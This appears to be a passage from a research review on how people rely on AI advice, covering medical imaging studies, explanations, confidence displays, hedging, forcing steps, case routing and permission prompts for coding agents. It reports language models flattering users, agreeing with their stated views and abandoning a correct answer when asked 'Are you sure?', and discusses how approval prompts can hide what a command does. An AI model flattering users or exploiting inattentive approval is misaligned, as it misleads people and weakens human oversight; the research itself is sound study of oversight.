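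Suppose software decides 10,000 cases and makes 200 minor errors, each doing 1 unit of harm, and 5 severe errors, each doing 100. The total harm is 700 units. A reviewer then catches 3 of the severe errors and 50 of the minor ones, but wrongly overrules the software in 250 other cases, causing a minor error each time. The team makes 402 errors instead of 205, and its accuracy falls from about 98% to 96%. But the total harm falls to 600 units, because only 2 severe errors remain.

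This depends on the reviewer not causing severe errors herself. If one of the correct decisions she overrules is a cancer warning, the harm is back to 700, and if two are, the team does worse than the software alone. People who defend a human check often count the disasters it prevents, but they should also count those that happen because someone dismissed a correct warning.

Few experiments directly measure whether people with AI do better than either alone, but one gives some indication. In a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, reported in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, 10 readers examined 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. The set included 14 cancers that the tool had missed. The median reader detected 71% of these when reading alone and 39% with the tool.

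The tool alone would have found none of the 14, so readers who used it still protected against its worst errors. But seeing its output made them miss almost half of the cancers they would otherwise have caught. Their unaided ability helps protect against the tool's failures, and it would decline with lack of practice.

Eye tracking showed that readers looked slightly less at the cancers the tool had missed, with 0.44 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) per second compared with 0.47. That difference seems too small to explain the whole drop in detection. The absence of a mark may also have changed how readers interpreted what they saw.

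The set included 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked. Surprisingly, readers correctly cleared 39% of these with the tool, compared with 21% without it. On one normal image, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone, but only two did so with the tool. The tool had marked several areas on that image but given them suspicion scores of 35% and 10%, and these low scores may have reassured readers. In signal detection terms, the tool may have made readers less ready to call anything suspicious, which would explain both the missed cancers and the better results on normal images.

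These rates will not hold in ordinary screening, because two thirds of the test mammograms showed cancer, whereas only a small proportion do in screening, and readers there would be less suspicious to begin with. Every reader also read the images without the tool first, so the order of the sessions could have affected the results.

A reviewer has a better chance of catching a severe error if she has information that the AI lacks. In Agarwal and colleagues' study, radiologists became more accurate when they saw the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert could not use. A reviewer can also help when an AI is given material unlike its training data. The tumour-cell AI in Rosbach and colleagues' experiment was trained on one collection of breast cancer images, and the researchers link its errors to differences between that collection and the others they used. An expert who noticed that the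 AI's estimates were badly off on one laboratory's samples could stop using it for those samples.

If the AI alone handles the cases it is confident about, as Agarwal and colleagues' analysis supports for some patients, this protection is lost when the AI is confidently wrong. Such errors hardly change the average result if they are rare, but an experiment with 324 patients cannot show that they are rare enough. Even if researchers found no catastrophic errors in 324 independent cases, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate would be 3 divided by 324, or almost 1 in 100. At that rate, a hospital system that reads 100,000 images a year would have more than 900 catastrophic errors a year.

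## Experiments that change what the interface tells the user

The suspicion scores in the Nottingham mammography study were one way to present an AI's output. A designer could have left them out, put them into words or explained them. Researchers test such choices by showing people the same AI answers through different interfaces. Some of the information an interface adds helps people tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and some only changes how often they follow the AI.

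### Explanations that argue and explanations that people can check

Designers add explanations so that users can see whether the AI's reasoning is sound. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal and colleagues tested this by asking people to classify beer and book reviews as positive or negative and to answer law school admission questions. Everyone who had the AI saw its answer and a confidence score. Some also saw the words that most influenced the answer highlighted. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right 84% of the time, about as often as people working alone, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes.

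On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the score alone and 88% with the score and highlights. The averages were similar because highlights made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. Short written arguments had the same effects on the law questions. This is probably because the highlights and arguments presented only the case for the AI's answer. If a review opens with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who sees the praise highlighted may not read to the end.

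Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw highlights were about 5% more accurate than people who saw only the score. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and they learned after each review whether they had been right, so they may have come to rely on the AI less.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence on both sides whenever the AI's confidence was low. As they had hoped, people then agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their accuracy did not improve. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so doubting it helped only when people could tell which 7 it had got wrong. Explanations that a researcher wrote did not improve accuracy either. Among participants judging beer reviews, 70% of those who saw these explanations found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those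 who saw only its confidence score.

Explanations worked better in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos and colleagues. People had to find the true exit of a maze among four, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path from the start to the suggested exit, which ran through a wall when the suggestion was wrong. In the first study, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes (10 and 25 squares a side), but in mazes of 50 squares a side, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong suggestions. A small maze takes little effort to solve, so the path saves hardly any. In a large maze, checking whether the path crosses a wall is much quicker than finding the way out.

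In a second study, the explanation gave the same path as a list of directions ("left, up, right"). The list was no better than no explanation, probably because people had to trace each step on the maze themselves. Another version turned the path blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. These results support the cost-of-checking model, in which people check an answer when the effort seems worthwhile.

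The maze results are consistent with Bansal and colleagues' findings because only the maze explanations let people verify the AI's answer easily. An unbroken path proves that the exit is correct, whereas a review can contain a highlighted positive phrase and still be negative overall. To check the AI's answer, people had to read the review, which was the original task and took only about 17 seconds. The mazes also gave explanations an unusual advantage, because the researchers made sure that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault. An ordinary AI system can produce a wrong answer with an explanation that looks flawless.

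People may also find an explanation clear without being able to use it to catch errors. Casolin and colleagues compared explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or did both. None helped the 274 participants more than advice without an explanation. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret, but people who saw them accepted more wrong advice.

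### Sources, critiques and visible reasoning

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) compared such explanations with links to sources in an experiment with 308 people. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources were more useful because they increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones.

 

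A source lets the reader check an answer against something outside the system, which the nurse with the barcode scanner could not do. This works only if the link leads to real evidence. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and notes that citations can increase trust even when they barely support the answer. Contradictions within an explanation also made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but designers cannot assume that every wrong answer will come with one.

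Some explanations point users to possible faults. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, describes several examples. In a 2022 study by Saunders and colleagues, people found 50% more mistakes in AI-written summaries when they also saw the AI's critique of its own summary. Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave people background facts from outside the model's training data. For instance, if a model called Johnny Cash a Canadian singer, the added fact might be that he was American. People agreed with 47% of wrong outputs with these facts and 61% without them. But the facts also made people more confident in their own judgment when the facts were wrong. Both studies used models from before 2025, whose mistakes may have been easier to expose with a single fact.

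Many newer systems can also display their intermediate steps. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study by He and colleagues in which showing people a language model's multi-step workflow made them more critical, but also increased their mental load and did not improve the team's performance. A list of steps gives the user more to read and, unlike the highlighted maze path, may not make an error easier to find.

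### Calibration and confidence scores

A system is calibrated if its answers are right as often as its confidence implies. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, 50 of them with 90% confidence and 50 with 60%. It is perfectly calibrated if it gets 45 right in the first group and 30 in the second. If it gets only 35 right in the first group and still gets 30 in the second, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points on half of its answers, and its average calibration error is 10 points.

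A calibrated score may not help someone decide which answers to check. Suppose a second assistant also gets 75 of the 100 questions right, but reports 75% confidence every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores give no reason to check one answer rather than another. Researchers measure how well scores separate right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. If ties count as half, the calibrated version of the first assistant has an AUC of 0.70, while the second assistant has an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance.

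*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used both measures to compare models' confidence with that of their users. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o-mini and estimated how likely each was to be right. They could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' confidence.

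So the models' probabilities contained information about likely errors that their prose did not convey. People also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. All three models date from before 2025, and newer ones may differ in accuracy and wording, but a gap will remain wherever an interface leaves out the information in the model's probabilities.

The obvious remedy is to show users the AI's confidence score. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the AI's answer and its score classified 89% of beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. Such complementary performance is rare, but no group saw the AI's answer without a score, so the score's contribution is unknown. The researchers also had to correct the scores first because they were poorly calibrated. Some participants followed the AI only when its score was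 above a level they had chosen, often between 80% and 90%. With uncorrected scores, the same habit could have led them to accept many more errors.

A single score cannot show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues therefore gave 192 people GPT-4o-mini's answers to eight hard medical questions. Four of the answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and the others saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or red shading on individual words. Shading made people agree with the model more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or open the links provided. None of the three displays reliably improved accuracy.

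The quality of the scores may explain part of this. The scores for whole answers and steps were the model's own confidence ratings, which often stay high when an answer is wrong. The shading depended on the probability of each word, which does not measure whether a claim is true. A model may split probability between "begin" and "start" while stating a correct fact, or assign high probability to a false drug name. The people who stopped searching may have treated the display as a check already done for them.

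People also don't respond to uncertainty in one predictable way. *Missing Pieces* (2024), a study that followed gig drivers over time, hypothesized that more detailed estimates would increase trust and ranges would reduce it, but found no such uniform effects. How accurate drivers thought the tool's estimates were helped predict whether they intended to keep relying on it, and adding their trust scores did not improve the prediction.

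### Doubt in words, and the correct answers it costs

Chatbots usually express doubt in words, which people interpret less consistently than numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. They relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 92% of those that began "I'm completely sure it's". They relied on 52% of answers that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's", although few writers would intend much difference between the two. The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, so small differences mean little.

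The 4% figure shows how hedging can lead people to reject correct answers. If a model opened 100 answers with "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 60 were right, people who responded this way would reject about 58 correct answers. Some would then look up the answer and lose only time, but others would replace a correct answer with a worse guess.

Kim and colleagues (2024) tested how people respond when an AI expresses doubt in its answers to medical questions. First-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance without eliminating it, according to a summary by Passi and colleagues. The 404 participants each answered eight yes-or-no questions, and most participants saw answers that Microsoft's Copilot had given in July 2023, half of which were wrong. Participants were right 64% of the time when the AI never hedged, 73% when it sometimes hedged in the first person, and 74% when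 they had no AI. The hedges therefore mostly offset the harm from an AI that was wrong unusually often.

Another group saw impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like...". In both groups, the AI hedged on some answers and not on others:

| Share of questions people answered correctly | AI did not hedge | AI hedged |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but...", AI right | 92.2% | 89.2% |
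| "I'm not sure, but...", AI wrong | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's unclear, but...", AI right | 94.8% | 83.1% |
| "It's unclear, but...", AI wrong | 32.8% | 48.0% |

With the impersonal hedge, people rejected about 17% of correct answers, compared with 5% when the AI did not hedge. If these effects held elsewhere, this hedge would improve accuracy only on answers that were wrong more than about 43% of the time. For the first-person hedge, the threshold would be about 26%. These thresholds are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of eight questions, but any hedge will do more harm than good if a model attaches it to answers that are nearly always right.

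The first-person hedge also made people less willing to use the system. Their average rating was 2.9 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people whose AI never hedged. The impersonal hedge didn't reduce willingness. A company that chose between the two hedges by asking users which system they would rather use could therefore pick the one that improved accuracy less.

Hedges also affected how people checked answers. With the first-person version, people reported searching the internet for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. But reports of checking can be unreliable. People in the groups that had the AI said they had used its linked sources on roughly two thirds of questions, but they opened a link on only about a third. Some may have counted reading a link's title as using the source.

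Hedges should do least harm when they match the model's real confidence. Steyvers and colleagues tested responses that opened with phrases ranging from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", then selected those whose wording happened to match the model's confidence. With this simulated system, people's confidence was better calibrated and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. Across those experiments, when people replaced the model's answer with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. To answer more accurately, they needed a reference book or an expert as well as a warning.

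### Length, fluency and agreement

Steyvers and colleagues varied the length and wording of the explanations that people saw with a model's answers. The long GPT-3.5 explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones had 34, and a third kind gave only the answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answer but no better at judging whether it was right. Their AUC, a measure of this ability, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest kind, a difference that could easily be chance.

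Passi and colleagues note that users often treat fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy. This can be reasonable with human advisers, since people who know nothing about a subject usually struggle to write a long, detailed answer about it. But a language model can easily produce one, whether or not the answer is right.

Models can also flatter users by agreeing with them. In one test that Passi and colleagues describe, more than 90% of models' answers to philosophical questions matched the views in users' descriptions of themselves. If a doctor tells such a model that she suspects a fracture, its agreement may add no evidence that she is right.

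Asking the model to confirm its answer may not help. Passi and colleagues describe a model that correctly locates the Taj Mahal, but apologises and says it is in Australia when the user asks "Are you sure?" A user who accepts the apology has rejected a correct answer because of her own question. These findings concern models from 2024 or earlier, and they describe what the models wrote rather than how users reacted. They show one way flattery can mislead people, but not how often it does.

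### General warnings and specific ones

Products such as ChatGPT and Gemini display a general warning that AI can make mistakes. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared this warning with cards that described particular risks with examples. All 500 participants then saw the same five health conversations, with answers from GPT-5.2. Those who had read the cards rated their trust in AI for health information at 2.73 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for those who saw only the general warning. Cards about health risks lowered trust more than cards about general risks.

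The cards did not make people more confident about deciding when to use AI, and both groups rated that confidence at nearly 4 out of 5. Among people who saw only the general warning, those who knew less about language models trusted them more. The cards also lowered trust most among people who knew less. This reduction is useful if they had been over-trusting the models, but the experiment did not measure whether anyone became better at rejecting wrong answers. It also had no group without a warning, so it cannot show whether the general warning has any effect.

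The cards may work less well in a real product. Participants had to wait five seconds on each card and rate its importance, and they answered questions about trust soon afterwards. A patient with an urgent question might skip the cards or forget them within a week. Even in the study, the cards reduced people's preference for a chatbot over a search engine for medical questions, but not for emotional companionship.

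A warning beside every answer cannot help people tell which answers are wrong. At best, it can make them follow the AI less often, which would help people who follow it too much and harm those who already reject good advice. In Skitka's flight experiment, a constant "Verify" prompt did not reduce errors.

More specific signals have sometimes worked. Passi and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people used a language model to research cars. Highlighting the words to which the model had assigned a low probability more than doubled people's accuracy, especially when the model was wrong. In a 2023 experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the same kind of highlighting gave programmers no benefit, but highlighting the code they would probably need to edit helped them finish faster and produce code that performed better on tests. The difference suggests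 that a signal should predict the errors that matter to the user, which a word's low probability may not do.

Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong, and it flags 100 answers, including 40 of the wrong ones. A user who carefully checks only the flagged answers does a tenth of the work of checking everything and can catch 80% of the errors. The other 10 errors are among the 900 unflagged answers, which she may check less carefully than she would if the assistant didn't flag any.

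## Experiments that change how and when the user must decide

Flagging a doubtful answer only suggests where the user should look. A designer can go further by making the user answer before the advice appears, or by deciding in advance which cases a person sees.

### Answering first, waiting or asking

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgment and pushes the person to reason about the decision. Doctors already use some, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing functions on 199 online participants. People looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which identified the right ingredient 75% of the time, suggested and explained replacements.

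In the ordinary designs, the AI's suggestion appeared at once. In the forcing designs, people either had to answer before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it. When the AI was wrong, people removed the ingredient it suggested 64% of the time with the ordinary designs and 48% with the forcing ones.

| Share who picked the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing |
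|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

(The middle row follows from the other two, because the AI was right on three quarters of the questions.)

Forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy that people lost when the AI was wrong, and it did not significantly improve accuracy overall. This is probably because, as the table shows, people gained about 19 percentage points on the questions the AI got wrong but lost about 5 on the more numerous questions it got right. They presumably rejected some correct advice or never asked for it. If those effects stayed constant, forcing would improve accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than about a fifth of the time, and could reduce accuracy with a better one. That threshold is rough because it comes from rounded averages.

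People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, though both differences could be due to chance. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the 30-second wait to the button.

Buçinca and colleagues also split participants by Need for Cognition, a questionnaire measure of how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who got both ingredients right from 2% to 11% among higher scorers and from 3% to 6% among lower scorers. Only the first increase was statistically significant, and the researchers concluded that forcing mainly benefits people who already enjoy effortful thinking.

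This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. On the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%. The groups differed more clearly in how much they trusted the AI. People who enjoy effortful thinking trusted it less with the forcing designs (3.56, compared with 3.89 without them), while the others rated their trust at 3.93 either way.

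### Experts who decide before seeing the AI

Asking users for an answer before showing them the AI's should suit radiologists, who form their own opinion of an image anyway. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Who Goes First?* with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars. The radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs and judged whether each of 33 possible abnormalities was present. Eleven saw the AI's estimates together with the image. The other eight recorded a diagnosis before seeing the estimates, and could then revise it.

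The eight hardly ever did. They changed 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, and kept their own answer in about 95% of the cases where the AI contradicted it. Their final diagnoses were 90% accurate and matched the AI's 89% of the time, while the AI was 94% accurate. These figures imply that the AI was right in about two thirds of the disagreements that remained, so most of them were wrong rejections. (The correct answers came from a majority vote of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves, so some of these "errors" are debatable.)

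Radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start reported 71% of the abnormalities it flagged, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The flag, a red triangle, appeared when the AI's confidence reached 60%. The evidence for an abnormality is almost the same at 59% as at 60%, so a sudden jump in diagnoses at that threshold suggests that radiologists were responding to the triangle. Fogliato and colleagues estimated a jump of 24 percentage points for the radiologists who saw the AI's output immediately and 11 for the others. Since the second group rarely revised their answers, much of their jump probably reflects differences between the images rather than the flag's influence.

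On abnormalities that radiologists usually agree about, the participants who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) and less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%). Overall accuracy was about the same, at 90% and 91%. With so few participants, differences this small could easily be due to chance. They still fit the pattern in the meal experiment, where a forcing step made people follow the AI less often whether it was right or wrong. However, these radiologists were already rejecting a lot of correct advice.

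The flag had little influence on whether radiologists reported abnormalities that needed urgent care. When the AI flagged one of these, the two groups reported it 67% and 65% of the time, compared with 76% and 65% for less serious ones. Perhaps radiologists looked harder when more was at stake, but Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing the main results. Answering first did not slow radiologists down, as both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. Those who answered first found the AI less useful, possibly because they had already made up their minds.

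### Friction with language models

Subtask delegation requires the person to think through part of a task. A language model breaks a question into smaller ones, answers those it is confident about and leaves the rest to the person. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5-mini on 191 questions that the model was least sure of. Compared with people working alone, accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 points on questions that required searching for facts. It did not rise on three sets of questions about spotting deception. Xu and colleagues think the model divided those questions by the topic of the conversation and so overlooked whether the speaker was being deceptive. Each set contributed at most a few dozen questions, so the exact gains are uncertain.

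They also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with an explanation, so that nobody could just accept a single suggestion. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions. When the model was wrong, people who saw its two answers did not do significantly better than people without help.

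A larger study found that such help can make people worse at catching errors. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to supervising AI, such as whether a model was lying or whether an agent's plan was unsafe. For each question, they took the most common answer among three people. Subtask delegation using a Gemini model raised accuracy from 62.5% to 64.5% overall, but lowered it from 36.2% to 21.8% on the questions Gemini got wrong. Giving people a choice of three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet similarly lowered accuracy from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong.

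These comparisons were not randomised, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the drop. The help also required less thought from users than its design suggests. On one set of questions about different cultures, the model filled in 96% of the subtasks beforehand, leaving the person nothing to answer in 86.5% of sessions. Any step that slows users down only when the model is uncertain will disappear when the model is wrong with high confidence.

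Giving people several answers to choose from didn't make them choose well either. The interface hid how the model ranked the answers. Even so, on questions about deception where the model's top-ranked answer was wrong but another was right, only 11% of those who picked one of the model's answers picked the right one. Each answer came with a short rationale, and the rationales for wrong answers may have sounded just as good.

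The losses included errors that a human check is supposed to prevent. People working alone recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans. That share fell to 81.2% with a choice of candidates and 84.9% with subtask delegation, although people also cleared more of the safe plans. *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2025 Microsoft report by Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, warns that remedies for over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with users.

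### Helping people accept good advice

Forcing is the wrong remedy for a user who already rejects too much of an algorithm's advice. She might be more willing to use the algorithm if she could adjust its output slightly, and a limit on the size of the adjustment would also limit the harm. In Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasts of student performance, the model's average error was 4 percentile points smaller than people's. If people could move each of the model's forecasts by up to 4 points, even the worst possible adjustments would leave them no less accurate on average than they were alone. With a limit of 10 points, their average error could be 6 points larger than when they forecast alone, but only if every adjustment went the full 10 points in the wrong direction.

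A tight limit on adjustments also stops people from using decisive information. A forecaster who knows that a student has dropped out needs to discard the forecast rather than move it by 4 points. An interface could allow small adjustments freely and prompt her for a reason before a large one, so that she can still overrule the model when she has information it lacks.

People who can edit a model's answers don't always correct the wrong ones. In Shi and colleagues' version of subtask delegation, people could change any answer the model had filled in. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 points on questions the model got right, so they rejected less of its correct output, but they also accepted more of its errors.

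Training can instead try to teach people when the system fails, though Berger and colleagues' reanalysis gave only weak support for this kind of feedback. The trainer has to decide how many errors to include. If a tool is wrong once in 100 cases, someone who practises on 100 ordinary cases will see about one error, which is too few to reveal a pattern. If the tool is wrong in half of the practice cases, the trainee can learn what errors look like but may conclude that the tool is wrong half the time. Unless she also learns the tool's ordinary error rate, the training could replace over-trust with under-trust.

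### Sending each case to a person or the AI

An organisation can also decide who handles which cases, so that people don't have to weigh every piece of advice. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. The study was part of work on amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems, including systems that outperform them. The task was to check 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

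The AI judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, and the majority verdict of several people was correct for 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people got 71.3% right and the AI got 60.5%, a difference of about 30 sentences. Sending those 280 to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. These people never saw the AI's advice, so they didn't have to judge it. The researchers chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

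Jain and colleagues then tested what help to give people on the difficult sentences. They compared ten groups of about 72 people each, including one without help. Among the 280 sentences, people without help were 71.3% accurate on those the AI got right and 61.5% accurate on those it got wrong. People shown the AI's search results and selected quotations, but not its reasoning or verdict, were 79.3% and 64.0% accurate. The second increase could be due to chance, but the evidence did no detectable harm when the AI was wrong.

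Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised people's accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when the AI was wrong, it made them significantly less accurate than people who had no help. The quotations were probably more useful because they can be sound even when the AI draws the wrong conclusion from them. A debate format, in which the AI argued for both verdicts, made no clear difference in either case, possibly because people ignored it.

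Combining the routing with evidence for the human raters brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. Routing accounted for 1.6 points of the improvement over the AI alone, and the other 2 points came when raters also had the evidence. The 2-point gain is less certain because the raters with evidence worked in a later round that was open to people with earlier practice. The comparison between the ten groups is better proof that evidence helped.

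Practice changed which kinds of help worked. In a later round, the average rater without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. For these more practised raters, the evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and the full output with verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy. This is probably because they had become much better than the AI on sentences where it was right only 60% of the time, so its verdict was of little use to them. Routing still helped, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%.

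The two newer studies with language models found much less benefit from routing. Xu and colleagues raised accuracy from 68.9% with GPT-5-mini alone to 69.3%. People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of questions, and the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Shi and colleagues had more to gain, since a perfect choice between Sonnet's answers and people's would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. They tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and human answers. Even when they chose the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the person or the model alone, whichever was more accurate.

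People and models made different mistakes in that study, but the models' confidence scores were too poor a guide to which one to believe. Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUC of 0.73 and Gemini's had 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. An organisation that wants to route cases therefore needs to test whether its AI's confidence identifies the cases that people handle better, rather than assume so from a success in fact-checking.

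### The MASAI trial of breast cancer screening

A hospital can also use AI to decide how many people examine each case. The Swedish trial Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

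The trial's last major result is the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a screening that did not detect them and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The final publication, by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reports these together with the accuracy of each method. The detection figures below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, as summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*

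| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44.2%. There were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers set out to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and narrowly did. They did not show a decrease, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", therefore goes beyond what the trial established. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), but the researchers present this only as a description.

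The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. The AI group had roughly 75 more of those and only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would not have appeared as interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found some of them, so those women could start treatment earlier. Others may never have caused harm, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, so it cannot show how much the extra detection benefited women.

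The saving in work must come mainly from the reallocation of readers, because marks on an image cannot remove a second reader. If every mammogram previously needed two readings, a 44% fall means an average of about 1.1. Radiologists may have found the extra cancers because of the marks, or because they knew from the scores which women were at high risk. The trial had only two groups, so it cannot separate these effects. A trial with four groups could, by testing each way of assigning readers both with and without the marks.

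Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that reallocation can find more cancers even if radiologists don't see the AI's output while reading. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a case with a high enough AI risk score went to a consensus meeting even when neither had selected it. This method performed better than conventional reading. It protects the first readings from the AI's influence, but it keeps both readers, so it doesn't save work the way MASAI's method did.

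That influence could still have led radiologists to miss cancers in some women in MASAI. In the Nottingham experiment, readers using an AI tool missed cancers that they had found without it. In MASAI, only one radiologist read a scan with a low score, and the software may not have marked the cancer on the image. The interval cancer results, which include any cancers missed this way, make it unlikely that the workflow as a whole increased missed cancers by a fifth or more, but a radiologist may still have overlooked individual cancers because the software failed to detect them.

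## Evidence from people supervising AI agents

A person supervising an AI agent may have to judge hundreds of actions in a session, and the agent pauses until she answers. Radiologists in the MASAI trial, by contrast, judged one image at a time and could leave an image until later. Most of the direct evidence on how people supervise agents dates from 2026, and much of it concerns agents that write software.

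### How a permission prompt works

The language model inside an agent only produces text, so a surrounding program, known as the harness, carries out each action specified in that text and returns the result to the model. This cycle repeats until the model finishes the task or the user stops it.

A permission prompt pauses the agent until the user allows or refuses its next action. Under its original default settings, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, could read a project's files freely but needed approval before changing a file or running a command. A user who tires of the prompts can tell Claude Code not to ask again about a kind of command, or switch the prompts off.

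An approval prompt usually shows a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. To judge the request, the user would have to read the file, which uses up some of the time she hoped to save. Simple tasks can also produce obscure prompts. When the researchers asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file, it wrapped the edit in a long script with its own error checks.

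### Approval rates and a planted command

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported 93%. In the August post, Anthropic announced that an automated check would replace most prompts by default on several of its plans.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because the careful reviewer in the earlier signal detection example would also have approved about 95% of them.

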